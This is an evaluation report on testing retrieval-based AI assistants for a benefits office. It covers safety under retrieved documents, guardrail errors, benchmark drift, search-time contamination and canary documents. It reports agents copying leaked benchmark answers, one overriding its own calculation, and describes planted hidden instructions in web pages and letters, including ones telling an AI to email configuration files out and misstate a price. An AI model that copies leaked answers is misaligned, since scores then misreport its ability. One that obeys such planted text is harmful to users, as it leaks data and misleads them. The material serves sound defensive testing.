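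Removing unsafe documents may not help much even when the filter works. In *SafeSearch*, Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025) tested a search agent that they had trained only to answer questions correctly. The agent, based on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, gave harmful replies to 36.3% of one set of harmful requests. Removing unsafe documents from its search results lowered this only to 35.2%. They then trained the same model for both accuracy and safety, with a penalty for unsafe search queries. The rate fell to 0.2%, and the agent answered quiz questions as accurately as before. The loss of safety is therefore avoidable, at least in a small model, by training the model to be safe while it searches.

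Many systems also have a guardrail, a separate model that checks questions and replies for harmful content. Documents can make a guardrail make mistakes too. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, She, Peterson and colleagues (2025) had five guardrail models judge 6,795 harmful questions with and without five retrieved Wikipedia documents. The documents changed 11% of the verdicts on average, and 72% of those changes were from right to wrong. When the guardrails judged replies, adding documents to the question changed 8% of the verdicts, although the replies were identical.

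The office could avoid this problem by showing the guardrail only the question and the reply. The documents could then affect its verdict only by changing the reply. However, without the documents, the guardrail could not check whether a reply reveals something from a confidential file.

### How far to trust automated safety judges

All these experiments used AI models to grade at least some of the replies, because grading thousands by hand would take too long. The graders often disagree. Of all the replies in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Llama Guard 3 flagged 14% as unsafe, ShieldGemma 17% and WildGuard 20%. Agreement between pairs of graders, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), was between 0.47 and 0.66.

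The overall rates hide much larger differences between subjects. For questions about fraud and scams, Llama Guard 3 flagged 14.8% of replies and WildGuard 16.2%, but ShieldGemma flagged only 0.2%. If the benefits office had used ShieldGemma alone, it would have concluded that the models were almost perfectly safe on the subject that matters most to it.

Comparisons between conditions are more reliable than the rates themselves. Indira Saravanan and Fraser found that the three judges generally agreed about which conditions made a model more or less safe. An office checking whether an update has made its assistant less safe should therefore use the same judge before and after the update, and have people check a sample of the replies on the subjects it cares about. A different judge would probably have changed An and colleagues' figure of 9.2%, but the rise from 0.3% is too large to dismiss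 for that reason.

### Do current models still have this weakness?

Most of the models in these experiments are small or old. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out commercial models because their questions would have violated the providers' terms of service. Nawal and colleagues did test some, and found that warning pages raised the scores of GPT-4, o4-mini and a Claude Sonnet model by less than 0.1 points, compared with an average of 0.45 for the open models. The scores of two Gemini models rose by 0.39 and 0.61.

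*SciHazard* covers 31 systems, including newer ones. OpenAI's o3 refused 82% of hazardous questions, while o3 Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, refused 45%. Google's Gemini Deep Research refused slightly more often than Gemini 3.1 Pro alone, but Li and colleagues scored the answers it did give as more harmful (3.01 compared with 2.33 on a scale that goes up to 5). Research agents differ from chat models in their instructions and tools as well as their access to documents, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of the documents.

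The same limitation applies to the most recent evidence, from October 2026. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) put four OpenAI models into five software systems for scientific agents and gave each combination 50 harmful chemistry requests. They tried each request three times and counted it as a failure if any reply was harmful. GPT-5.2 failed on 2% of requests by itself and on 72% inside a system called DrugAgent. DrugAgent raised the failure rate by 46 percentage points for GPT-5.5, by 18 for GPT-5.6-Luna, and by 0 for GPT-6-Luna. Two of the other systems left GPT-6-Luna's rate unchanged, and two lowered it slightly.

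The newest model had not overcome the problem as fully as these results suggest. Lee and colleagues also tried an automated attacker that reworded its requests in response to the model's replies. It succeeded against GPT-6-Luna on 2% of requests when the model worked alone, and on 8% to 30% when it worked inside one of the five systems. Testing with only a fixed list of harmful questions would not have shown this difference.

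None of these studies tests a leading 2026 model under fixed instructions, changing only the documents. A buyer of such a model has some reason to expect results closer to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's than to Llama-3-8B's, but would have to run that comparison to find out.

### How much a new document can change a safety score

For a system that already uses retrieval, the main question is what happens when the documents change again. An and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate. Let a be the share of harmful questions for which the system retrieves at least one unsafe document, s the rate of unsafe replies when all the documents are safe, and v the rate when at least one is unsafe. The overall rate is

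(1 − a)·s + a·v.

For Llama-3-8B, with a at 5.3%, this gives the observed 9.2%. If the store grew until a reached 20% while s and v stayed the same, the rate would rise to 12.6%. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it would rise from 1.0% to 1.9%. Deleting every unsafe document would lower Llama-3-8B's rate only to 7.9%, still far above its 0.3% without documents.

In practice, s and v may change too. The results for related and random documents show that s depends on whether the safe documents are related to the question. The value of v will depend on how directly a document answers the question. An estimate based on March's documents could therefore be wrong in October, even if the office knew exactly how many unsafe documents it had added.

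The office can prepare for this before release by asking the assistant harmful questions with its current documents, with related documents that lack the answer, and with documents that contain it, such as the investigators' manual the office might add later. If the assistant still refuses when the documents contain the answer, the office has evidence that the refusals don't depend on gaps in the rules database. If the assistant refuses only when the answer is missing, the office should repeat the test whenever it adds documents on a sensitive subject.

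## Benchmarks on frozen, dated and live documents

Few buyers run experiments like these before choosing a system. Most start with public benchmarks, which are sets of questions on which developers publish comparable scores. A benchmark for systems that search also needs documents. Its makers can supply one frozen collection or a series of dated snapshots, or they can let systems search the live web.

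| Test documents | What a score describes | What a later tester can repeat | What the score leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| One frozen collection | The system on those documents | The whole test | The effect of any later change |
| Dated snapshots | The system at several past dates | The whole test | The effect of changes unlike past ones |
| Live web | The system and its search engine on the day of the test | Only the questions | Why a later score differs |

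### One frozen collection

OpenAI's BrowseComp has 1,266 questions whose answers are easy to check but hard to find. Agents usually search the live web for the answers. *BrowseComp-Plus* replaces the web with 100,195 saved documents, so that every agent searches the same text. OpenAI's o3 model was given each question with its answer and asked to find web pages that supported every clue in the question. Fourteen students then spent more than 400 hours checking that the pages were enough to answer each question. To make the search harder, *BrowseComp-Plus* also splits each question into about seven simpler ones and adds the Google results for those as distractors.

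With the documents fixed, a tester can change one component at a time. GPT-5, a model from 2025, answered 55.9% of the questions correctly with keyword search and 70.1% with an embedding retriever, so the better retriever added 14 points. With live Google search it scored 59.9%, but a tester can't tell how much of that was due to GPT-5 and how much to Google. GPT-4.1 scored only 14.6% with keyword search but 93.5% with all the supporting documents in its prompt, so its main problem was finding the documents.

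Freezing the web also changed the test. Only 830 of the 1,266 questions remain. The o3 model gave no usable evidence for 124, the makers could not download some of the pages for another 137, and they dropped 175 during the human checks, mostly because the annotators could not complete the evidence. Questions that depend on obscure or short-lived pages may therefore be missing. With about six supporting documents per question, up to 5% of the collection is evidence for at least one question, a far larger share than on the web.

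Testers can also delete documents from a saved collection. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) describes an experiment that removed all the supporting documents from BrowseComp-Plus and left the distractors. Six models each had four attempts at every question. On average, they answered 26.1% of the questions correctly at least once without search, and 6.2% when they searched the depleted collection. MiniMax M2.5's score fell from 44.5% to 8.0%.

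The paper treats this as a weakness, since the agents abandoned correct answers they could have given from memory. The benefits office might disagree, because it does not want replies from memory when a rule is missing from its database. The office would need to know whether the agents admitted that they had found nothing or gave a wrong answer, but the scores do not show this because the experiment counted only right answers.

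Some tests freeze the search results too. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) describes a task in which every system receives the same ten scientific papers for each question and must answer from those alone. This isolates the language model's ability to pick out evidence, but it doesn't test the retriever, which growth in the document store affects first.

### Scores that fall from one snapshot to the next

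LongEval, a yearly competition for search systems, tests the same system on snapshots from different dates. One of its 2026 tasks used scientific papers from three periods of 2025. Wu and Yang (2026), in *Submitted and Diagnostic Analysis of Full-Text Temporal Retrieval for LongEval-Sci*, report the official results for their own systems and two baselines. The score, nDCG@10, rates the first ten search results from 0 to 1 and gives more credit for relevant documents near the top. If s<sub>1</sub> is a system's score in the first period and s<sub>t</sub> its score in a later one, its relative change is

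RC = (s<sub>1</sub> − s<sub>t</sub>) / s<sub>1</sub>.

A positive relative change means a fall. Wu and Yang's best system fell from 0.285 to 0.180, a relative change of 0.105/0.285, or 36.8%. The official keyword-search baseline fell by 48.1%, from 0.270 to 0.140.

| System | March–May | June–August | September–November | Fall, first to last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search of full text, with publication dates | 0.285 | 0.267 | 0.180 | 36.8% |
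| Keyword search of full text | 0.275 | 0.239 | 0.153 | 44.5% |
| Keyword search of titles and abstracts (baseline) | 0.270 | 0.236 | 0.140 | 48.1% |
| Embedding search of titles and abstracts (baseline) | 0.228 | 0.189 | 0.125 | 45.2% |

Search scores fell by a third to a half over six months, but new papers may not account for the whole drop. The test infers which papers are relevant from what users clicked, and the published scores do not separate the effect of new papers from that of any change in the questions or clicks.

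Labels of this kind can also make adding documents look more harmful than it is. Wu and Yang found that, in the training data for the first period, every dated paper labelled relevant had appeared before March 2025. Papers added from March to May could therefore lower a system's score but not raise it, however useful they were. The benefits office would have the same problem if it added a clearer leaflet on part-time work without updating its relevance labels.

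*LongEval at CLEF 2025* (Cancellieri, El-Ebshihy and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 competition's web task, which used monthly snapshots from the French search engine Qwant. Teams built their systems with data from June 2022 to February 2023, and the organizers tested the unchanged systems on later months, up to August 2023. Each month had its own documents, queries from Qwant's users, and relevance labels, which a statistical model estimated from clicks. Most scores fell clearly between March and August. Cancellieri and colleagues connect this with the shrinking overlap between the monthly document collections, but the queries and clicks also changed, so the results cannot show which change was responsible.

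In the science task that year, scores rose instead. One keyword-search system scored 0.102 on 99 questions from late 2024 and 0.292 on 492 different questions from January 2025. A month of new papers is unlikely to have almost tripled its score, so differences in the questions and their click labels probably explain much of the rise.

The organizers' remedy is to compare each system with a reference system on the same snapshot, so that both are tested on the same questions, documents and labels. Wu and Yang's best system improved by this measure, with its lead over the baseline growing from 5.6% (0.015/0.270) in the first period to 28.6% (0.040/0.140) in the last. The comparison cancels out anything that makes a month harder for both systems to the same degree, but not a shift toward questions that suit one of them better. It also doesn't measure how good the results are for users, because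 a system can extend its lead while getting worse.

### Separating new documents from new questions

The benefits office can avoid the confusion with one additional test. Let S(Q, D) be the share of questions Q that the assistant answers correctly from documents D, according to the rules in force at the date of D. Write Q and D for March's questions and documents, and Q′ and D′ for October's. Then

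S(Q′, D′) − S(Q, D) = [S(Q, D′) − S(Q, D)] + [S(Q′, D′) − S(Q, D′)].

The first bracket is the effect of new documents and rules on the old questions, and the second is the effect of the new questions. Suppose the assistant scores 94% in March and 86% in October, each time on that month's questions. If it scores 91% on March's questions with October's documents and rules, then 3 points of the fall come from the documents and rules and 5 from the questions. Monthly scores like LongEval's would show only the total fall of 8 points.

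Kuissi, Subrahmanyan and colleagues (2026), in *Still Fresh?*, measured something close to the first bracket. They collected the code and documentation of LangChain, a toolkit for building applications with language models, and nine related software projects as they stood in October 2024 and October 2025. For both snapshots, they used the same 203 questions that programmers had asked about LangChain on Stack Overflow. GPT-4o had already broken the answers into 640 key facts. A second model judged which passages in each snapshot supported those facts, so the relevance labels were up to date.

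LangChain's own part of the collection shrank by 67% that year, but the 2025 documents still supported 639 of the 640 facts, enough to fully answer 202 of the 203 questions. Much of the material had moved to other projects, and LangChain's share of the supporting passages fell from 51% in 2024 to 25% in 2025.

Most search scores fell only a little. On a measure that rewards varied evidence near the top of the results, the best embedding model fell from 0.503 to 0.480, while keyword search fell 18%, from 0.228 to 0.187. These falls are much smaller than those in LongEval's 2026 task. The difference is consistent with changes in questions and labels causing part of LongEval's decline, but the two studies also used different subjects and measures.

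However, the study judged answerability by checking whether the new documents supported key facts from old answers, not whether those answers were still right. One question was about an error when loading a document reader in LangChain. By 2025, the largest share of the passages supporting its answer came from LlamaIndex, a competing toolkit, and these may not help a programmer who uses LangChain. At the benefits office, last year's page on the earnings limit would fully support last year's answer, even if the limit has since changed.

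The collection also included competitors that covered the same topics. By contrast, if staff delete the only page on backdated claims from the office's rules database, the database has no page from another organization to replace it.

### Rankings can hold while scores fall

In the 2026 LongEval table, all four systems kept the same rank in every period, although their scores fell by 37% to 48%. A benchmark can therefore identify the better system without accurately predicting how well either one will perform.

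Researchers often measure the stability of a ranking with Kendall's tau. Take every possible pair of systems and count how many pairs are in the same order on both dates and how many have swapped. If there are no ties,

τ = (pairs in the same order − swapped pairs) / all pairs.

A τ of 1 means that no pair swapped, and a τ of −1 means that every pair did. The share of swapped pairs is (1 − τ)/2. Because τ depends only on the order, it would still be 1 if every score fell by 40%.

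Kuissi and colleagues compared 14 search methods, which make 91 pairs. For the share of relevant passages found in the top 50 results, tau was 0.978, meaning that only one pair swapped. For how many of a question's key facts the top 20 results covered, tau was 0.692, or about 14 swapped pairs. One embedding model rose from ninth place to joint fourth on that measure. How stable a ranking is therefore depends partly on what the test measures. The second measure matters more to an office whose replies must combine several rules, and the old ranking was a weaker guide on that measure.

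In LongEval's 2025 web task, tau was 0.930 between March and May and 0.893 between March and August, so about 5% of pairs swapped over the longer period. In the science task, tau was only 0.500, so a quarter of the pairs swapped within a couple of months.

The top ranks, where buyers look, can change even when tau is high. These are the scores of August's three leading web systems and the keyword-search baseline.

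| System | March 2023 | May 2023 | August 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team RISE | 0.487 | 0.484 | 0.381 |
| Baseline that favors documents with past clicks | 0.529 | 0.498 | 0.374 |
| Team RACOON, best run | 0.546 | 0.452 | 0.368 |
| Keyword-search baseline | 0.282 | 0.293 | 0.254 |

The top three systems in August had ranked in the opposite order in March. RACOON's system lost 33% of its score and the past-clicks baseline lost 29%. Both used relevance information from earlier months. RISE, which relied more on matching queries to page titles and web addresses, lost 22%. Old clicks probably help less as the queries and pages they belong to disappear. Plain keyword search lost only 10%, but its score was never close to the leaders' scores. Cancellieri and colleagues likewise found that the most effective systems were often not the most stable.

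If the benefits office is choosing between two retrievers and one was far ahead on last year's documents, it can reasonably expect that retriever to stay ahead. It should not rely on a narrow lead. It also should not assume the score will hold, because an assistant that scored 94% in March might score 86% in October and still beat every competitor. All these figures measure search results, not replies, so the office cannot use them to detect excess answer churn, which is change in individual answers beyond ordinary variation.

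### Finding the test on the live web

Testing on the live web avoids the problem of outdated documents, but an agent can find the test's questions or answers online while it is being tested. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem as search-time contamination. Unlike the older problem of test data appearing in training, it can affect even a model that never saw the question in training, because the model can copy the answer from the web.

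In a test on three benchmarks, three search agents from the company Perplexity sometimes retrieved a copy of the benchmark from Hugging Face, a website for sharing datasets and models. This happened for about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, about 1% in SimpleQA, and 2% to 4% in GPQA. In one case, an agent calculated its own answer, found a different one in a copied dataset, and gave that one instead.

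Han and colleagues reran the affected questions with Hugging Face blocked, to check whether those questions were just easier. Accuracy on them fell by about 15 points. They made up 3.4% of Humanity's Last Exam, so the effect on the total score would be about half a point (0.034 × 15).

The true effect may be larger, because the check covered only certain addresses on one website. When Han and colleagues limited the search to pages from before each benchmark's release, scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA fell further below normal. The date filter may have removed useful sources that any researcher could fairly consult, as well as pages with leaked answers.

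Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA require users to request access, but people who had access uploaded open copies, and some removed the marker text that helps developers keep the questions out of training data. A tester can block only the sites already known to host copies. Han and colleagues therefore recommend combining several filters with checks of the agent's search logs, and they want developers to publish both the filters and the results. However, publishing full logs can spread the questions and answers to new pages, so a test on the live web can change the documents available to the next test.

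The same thing can happen inside an organization. Suppose staff at the benefits office save the 500 test questions and the answer key in the rules database. By October the index includes them, the retriever finds a near-perfect match for every test question, and the score approaches 100%. The office should keep its test files somewhere the assistant cannot search.

### How much leaked answers raise scores

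*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three types of contamination, because a benchmark's name in an address does not prove that an agent saw an answer. In benchmark metadata leakage, a search returns addresses that point to the benchmark or to sites that host such tests. In question-context leakage, the agent opens a page that has the question's text, or the passage it is based on, but no answer. In explicit answer leakage, the page has both the question and the answer.

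Researchers tested the agent Tongyi DeepResearch on six sets of medical questions. To detect leaked answers, software compared web addresses and wording, and a language model judged whether a page revealed the answer. On one set that people also checked, this judge found 83% of the explicit leaks and raised no false alarms. Leakage was worst on MedMCQA, a set of exam questions that has been online for years. The agent found leaked answers to almost a quarter of them.

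| What the agent found (MedMCQA) | Questions | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the benchmark | 533 | 90.2% |
| Suspicious addresses only | 934 | 84.4% |
| The question's text or source, but no answer | 115 | 61.7% |
| The answer | 507 | 94.9% |

At first glance, some contamination seems to make agents worse. A likelier explanation is that agents search longer when a question is hard, which gives them more chances to come across the benchmark. The groups in the table therefore differ in difficulty, and subtracting one percentage from another does not give the effect of a leak. Following the agent through each question gives better evidence. Just before it found a leaked answer, its current answer was right 19% of the time, and one step later it was right 79% of the time. (Steps with no answer yet counted as wrong, which lowers the first figure.)

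Wang and colleagues conclude that contamination can inflate scores by up to 4%. That figure appears to come from 149 biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The agent answered 37 of the 149 correctly (24.8%), and 16 of the 77 that showed no sign of contamination (20.8%), a difference of 4 points. The comparison assumes that the two groups were equally hard. The sample of 77 is also small, and the 95% interval for its score runs from roughly 12% to 32%.

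The software detected answer leaks in only three of the 149 questions, and the agent got all three right. If it had failed all three without the leaks, its score would have been 34 out of 149, or 22.8%. The leaks therefore added at most about 2 percentage points, unless the software missed some.

Other agents found leaks at very different rates. In a sample of 100 questions from MedQA, another medical exam set, Gemini Deep Research visited a page with the question and its answer for 60, and Step Deep Research for 9. Valyu Deep Research, which seems to search selected sources such as the medical database PubMed, visited none, but its rate was 78% on a benchmark made from PubMed articles. Restricting an agent to selected sources therefore helps prevent leaks only if the benchmark was not made from those sources.

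Gemini scored 99% with web search and 97% without, so its 60 leaks had little effect on the result. A high rate of contamination can therefore inflate a score only slightly, but a test on which the agent sees most of the answers gives little evidence about how well it searches.

Anthropic ran into the same problem with BrowseComp. In a revision of its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the company reported that an improved check had flagged 11 problems that a team of agents had solved in an unintended way. Anthropic blocked the leaks and ran those problems again. The agents still solved 8 of them, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%, which matches a loss of 3 problems out of 1,266. Marking all 11 as wrong would have lowered the score to about 85.9%.

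For a single agent, Anthropic later flagged three solutions that the original check had missed, and marked them as wrong without a rerun. So even a developer that has the complete logs and looks for leaks may miss some at first. An outside buyer who sees only the final score can't check for leaks at all.

### Questions newer than the model

Like contamination, knowledge from training can make a search benchmark overstate an agent's ability to search. *LiveBrowseComp* reports that MiniMax M2.5 solved 44.5% of BrowseComp questions within four attempts without any tools, and that search added 28.5 percentage points, for a total of 73.0%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 20.4% without tools, and search added 49.4 points, for a total of 69.8%. A buyer whose documents are private should prefer the agent that depends less on memory, but couldn't identify it from these similar totals.

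LiveBrowseComp has 335 questions, each of which depends on a fact published in the 90 days before the benchmark was built. The facts come from six regularly updated sources on subjects such as news events, films, sports matches and earthquakes. The benchmark excludes widely reported events, which a model might learn about soon after they happen. Reviewers looked for older pages that also answered each question, and rejected the question if they found enough of them. Three other people then tried to answer each remaining question by web search, and questions that any of them solved within 30 minutes were dropped.

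Without search, every model scored below 2%. With search, scores were 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, and the BrowseComp ranking no longer reliably predicted which agent would do better. People needed about the same effort for both sets, so the new questions do not seem to be inherently harder. Rankings held up well in the LangChain study, where the documents moved but the questions stayed the same, but they did not hold up here, probably because questions that no model could answer from memory removed an advantage that only some models had.

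New questions become less useful over time. The training data of next year's models may include all 335 facts, and the answers may leak onto the web as BrowseComp's did. Archived snapshots of the benchmark let others repeat the test, but a repeat with a newer model may measure memory again. The alternative is to write new questions regularly, which costs money and makes each round's scores harder to compare with the last.

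LiveBrowseComp also excludes facts that might change within the 90 days, such as a film's total earnings, so that each question has one lasting answer. It therefore tests whether an agent can find something new, but not whether it will detect that a new rule has replaced an old one, a change that matters greatly to the benefits office.

### Choosing between reproducibility and realism

Settling disputes requires a score that others can reproduce. If the supplier of the office's assistant claims that a new retriever is better, the office can test the claim by running both versions on the saved documents from March. On the live web, a difference between Monday's score and Friday's might come from the retriever, the search engine or the pages. Running both versions at the same time, in random order, removes most of this problem because the web is nearly the same for both. But the office still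 can't tell from such a comparison whether this month's web is harder than last month's.

Developers also tune their systems on the frozen documents. If the office chooses every setting by its score on March's documents, the assistant may suit those documents unusually well. In LongEval, for example, the systems that used past clicks led in March and lost the most by August. The office should therefore keep some later snapshots out of development and use them only for the final comparison.

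Realism matters more for a claim about how claimants fare now, which requires current documents, current questions and an answer key that follows the current rules. To cover both needs, the office could save a snapshot each month, run the old questions on it with an updated key, and add 100 new questions from that month's mail. Results on the old questions would show how changes in the documents had affected the assistant's performance, while results on the new ones would show how well it was handling that month's claimants. With 100 questions, a true accuracy of 90% could easily appear as 85% or 95%, so the office should not react to every monthly rise or fall.

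If the assistant also searches the web, the office can give a new model saved copies of the pages the old model fetched. This would show whether the new model reads the same evidence better, but the new model might have searched for other pages, which may no longer exist.

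## Canary documents: planting known content in a running system

A canary document is a harmless document with known content that someone adds to a document store to see whether and how the system uses it. An office can use this method even if it cannot save a snapshot of its store. The name comes from the canaries that miners carried to detect poisonous gas.

A canary document tests the AI system itself, and the tester usually asks the system for the document's content on purpose. Two other tools are easy to confuse with it. The marker text that helps developers keep benchmark questions out of training data is often called a canary string. Security teams also plant decoy files, such as a fake list of passwords, to detect intruders, since no employee has any reason to open them.

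Researchers also use "canary" for related methods. *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* (2026) adds meaningless strings to retrieved text and treats any reply that contains one as a sign that a user is copying the document store. *Who Stole Your Data?* (2025) adds facts to documents so that the documents' owner can detect when someone else's RAG system uses them without permission.

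### Four uses

*Behavioral Canaries* (2026) describes an audit of whether a company trains its models on users' private documents. As part of the audit, the auditor opens a test account, uploads realistic documents that contain a marker, asks questions that these documents fit best, and checks that the system retrieved them. The benefits office could adapt this procedure to answer four questions about its assistant.

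Planting a new fact shows how soon updates reach the assistant's answers. Staff write a page saying that this week's check phrase is "copper heron 4471". Before adding it, they ask the assistant for the phrase to confirm it can't answer yet. They add the page to the rules database at 9:00 and ask again every hour. If the phrase is missing at 11:00 and present at 12:00, the update took between two and three hours. If the retriever's log shows the page but the reply lacks the phrase, the index is up to date and the model failed to use the page. A real change, such as a new earnings limit, would be harder to interpret, because the assistant might have picked it up from a claimant's email.

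Deleting the page tests whether the system keeps old text. Staff first confirm that the assistant can give the phrase, then delete the page and keep asking the same question. If the phrase still appears, the system has kept a copy, perhaps in an index that nobody has rebuilt, a cache or a saved memory. The assistant's replies can also preserve the phrase, so the office should keep test replies out of any store that the assistant searches.

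Staff can also ask about something that was never in the documents. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) calls such questions knowledge-gap canaries. It counts any answer as a fault, even a correct one, because the system should have declined.

To test whether access limits hold, staff can put a unique code in a file that only fraud investigators may read. They first request the code through an investigator's test account, to confirm that the assistant can find it. They then request the code and a summary of the file through a caseworker's test account. *ContextLeak* (2025), which measures how much private text in a prompt leaks into replies, uses both random strings and false facts as canaries. Nobody could guess one of its 64-digit strings, so a single match almost certainly means a leak. But an assistant can reveal a file's contents without copying the code, so the office should also plant a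 distinctive fact.

A harmless instruction planted in a document shows whether the system obeys text it retrieves. For example, staff send the inbox a letter containing a sentence that tells any AI system reading it to save a draft titled "Canary 12", then ask the assistant to summarize the letter. They need to check the drafts folder as well as the reply, because the assistant might save the draft without mentioning it.

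### Planted pages on the open web

The best-known planted page is a joke article that the BBC reporter Thomas Germain posted on his own website in February 2026. It ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, put him first, and cited a South Dakota championship that does not exist. Within 24 hours, Google's AI and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking as fact, as he explains in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. According to a reprint of his BBC article in the Namibian Sun, Anthropic's Claude did not present the ranking as fact, and the other chatbots sometimes noted that the article might be a joke.

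Germain's test shows that one page can be enough, but not how often, because he reported no success rate. The test also became harder to interpret once he had published the result. A Business Insider reporter tried to displace him with a rival article and failed. Germain thinks this was mainly because his BBC article and several blog posts had repeated his claim, even though the BBC article said it was false. An anonymous commenter on Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026) later posted a reply in which the chatbot Grok correctly described the ranking as a deliberate fake. An anonymous comment is weak evidence, but Grok's answer would be unsurprising once the BBC's account was online.

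Others got similar results. Lily Ray, the search specialist who had tipped Germain off, made up an update to Google's search engine and wrote in Search Engine Journal that Google's AI Overviews repeated it within 24 hours. The software company Ahrefs planted conflicting stories about a made-up paperweight maker and asked eight AI platforms 56 questions. PPC Land reports that almost all the platforms used false details from other websites, although the company's own page denied them.

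Academic studies have since measured such effects with more control. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) published 27 posts on three topics across nine public platforms. Each post contained markers, such as an invented institute or an exact percentage, that had not appeared in answers or web searches beforehand. They asked ten AI search services the same questions every day. In the first week, 17.5% of 1,004 replies cited one of the posts and 7.5% contained a marker. The table counts only replies from the day a service first cited a post on the topic.

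| Topic | Services that cited a post | Replies citing a post | Replies containing a marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invented engineering concept | 8 of 10 | 63% | 32% |
| An invented keyboard | 3 of 10 | 36% | 5% |
| Whether AI will replace junior programmers | 3 of 10 | 19% | 4% |

Perplexity cited a post about the invented concept in 37% of these replies but never used a marker. A tester who looked only for the markers would have wrongly concluded that Perplexity had not found the posts.

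The delay before citation also varied. The Chinese service Doubao cited the invented concept on the first day, while ChatGPT and Wenxin took three to five days. Liu and colleagues deleted all the posts after day 11. Citations fell, but Doubao still cited the deleted posts about the concept on days 12 to 15. The test ended on day 15, so it is not known how much longer these citations would have continued.

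For *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026), Guerra, Jobe and colleagues published 56 web pages, each with a different invented story, such as a reason small aircraft are always red. After 25 days they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about each story in a neutral, an excited and a skeptical tone. Of the 504 replies, 31% used, cited or listed the planted page. Only 27% of the replies that used or cited a planted page included a warning about it.

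The site hosting a page made the largest difference. The rate was 56% for pages on an established website, 29% for pages on new sites the researchers had submitted to Google, and zero for pages on new sites they had not submitted.

### A council page with hidden instructions

*Hidden prompts in web content* (Saxton, 2026) describes a test in which the planted page, unlike those pages, contained instructions for the AI system. In September 2026 Saxton published a fake council page about bin collections, with prices and collection days. He hid six instructions in it for any AI system that read the page: write a file, run a command, create a task, email his configuration files to an outside address, start another agent, and say that the £52 service was free. He then asked his home system of AI agents about the bins in three ways: from his phone, in a run set up like his scheduled jobs, and through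 a research agent that could write files and send email.

Two of the instructions never reached a model, because the software that extracts text from web pages dropped them. The other four arrived as ordinary text. All three runs gave the right price and days, listed the four instructions as untrusted, and did not act on them. Saxton checked afterwards and found no new file, task, email or agent.

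This was a well-designed test, because Saxton established which instructions the models had received and looked for actions as well as words. But it was small, with four instructions in each of three runs, or 12 trials. Even if all 12 were independent, seeing no failures would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 22%. The four instructions were on the same page, so a model that rejected one would probably reject the others. If only the three runs were independent, the upper limit would be 63%. Saxton does not rely on the result either. A separate program in his system blocks an agent from writing, sending or running anything once it has read a web page.

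There is little published evidence on how organizations use canaries in their own document stores. Saxton's test comes closest, but he ran it on a system at home. In the other examples, outsiders tested public chatbots, and none of these tests shows how often canaries catch faults that staff would otherwise have missed.

### How many canaries are enough?

The reasoning behind the 3/n rule also gives the number of probes needed to find a fault. If a fault shows up in 5% of probes and the probes are independent, 59 probes give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, since 0.95<sup>59</sup> is about 0.05. For a fault that shows up in 20% of probes, 14 are enough for the same chance.

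It is hard to make canary tests independent of one another. Suppose the indexing software skips certain folders, which hold 5% of the pages in the rules database. A new page in one of those folders never reaches the assistant, and a page anywhere else always does. Asking about the same canary again then gives no new information, because the result depends only on where the page is. The table shows the chance of finding this fault with 60 questions if staff place the canaries at random among the existing pages.

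| Canary pages | Questions about each | Chance of seeing the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 95% |
| 12 | 5 | 46% |
| 6 | 10 | 26% |
| 1 | 60 | 5% |

If staff put all 60 canaries in a single folder, the chance falls back to about 5%, because the software skips either all of them or none. Canaries that share a template, an author or a file type have the same weakness when the fault depends on the shared feature.

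*Why RAGs Hallucinate* tests each system on 18 canary questions, three times each, for 54 trials. If repeats were fully independent, the trials would have a 94% chance of revealing a fault that occurs 5% of the time. If repeats always gave the same result, the chance would be 60%. Real results usually fall between these extremes.

Guerra and colleagues measured how much the page matters. On the same established website, all nine replies about one page cited it, while only one of the nine about another did. After they allowed for six factors, including the type of story and where the page appeared, differences between pages still accounted for about 37% of the remaining variation. A standard formula for grouped data gives the number of independent observations that n replies are worth, when there are m replies per page with correlation ρ:

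n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With nine replies per page and a correlation of 0.37, the 504 replies provide about as much information as 127 independent ones. This is only a rough guide, because the 0.37 comes from a statistical model and is not a direct correlation between replies. Still, it suggests the office would learn more from a new canary than from another question about an old one.

### What silence can mean

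A canary that produces no reaction may never have reached the model. The 15 pages on unsubmitted sites in Guerra and colleagues' study did not appear in any of 135 replies. The results for the other pages make it much more likely that the chatbots never found these 15 than that they found them and rejected the invented stories. Similarly, Liu and colleagues put 40 posts on their own website and got no citations in a week.

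The office can avoid this mistake by checking the retriever's log. If the supplier does not provide one, staff can include an ordinary detail in the canary and ask about that too. Saxton's runs all gave the right bin prices, so the page had reached the models when they ignored its instructions.

Even a canary that works as intended is weak evidence of how the system handles other documents. "Copper heron 4471" appears on only one page, whereas a new page on the earnings limit has to compete with the old page, guidance notes and years of letters. Liu and colleagues' posts likewise had much more effect on an invented concept than on a widely discussed question, though the topics also differed in other ways. The office could make its test more realistic by inventing an allowance, adding a page with its rate, and later adding a second page with a higher rate. It could then check whether the assistant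 gives the new rate while both pages are in the store.

A failed canary test is easier to interpret than a passed one. If a caseworker's account obtains the code planted in the investigators' file even once, the access limit has failed. If it never does, the office has learned only that the limit held for that file, those accounts and those questions. Another file may still have the wrong permissions.

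### Risks and remedies

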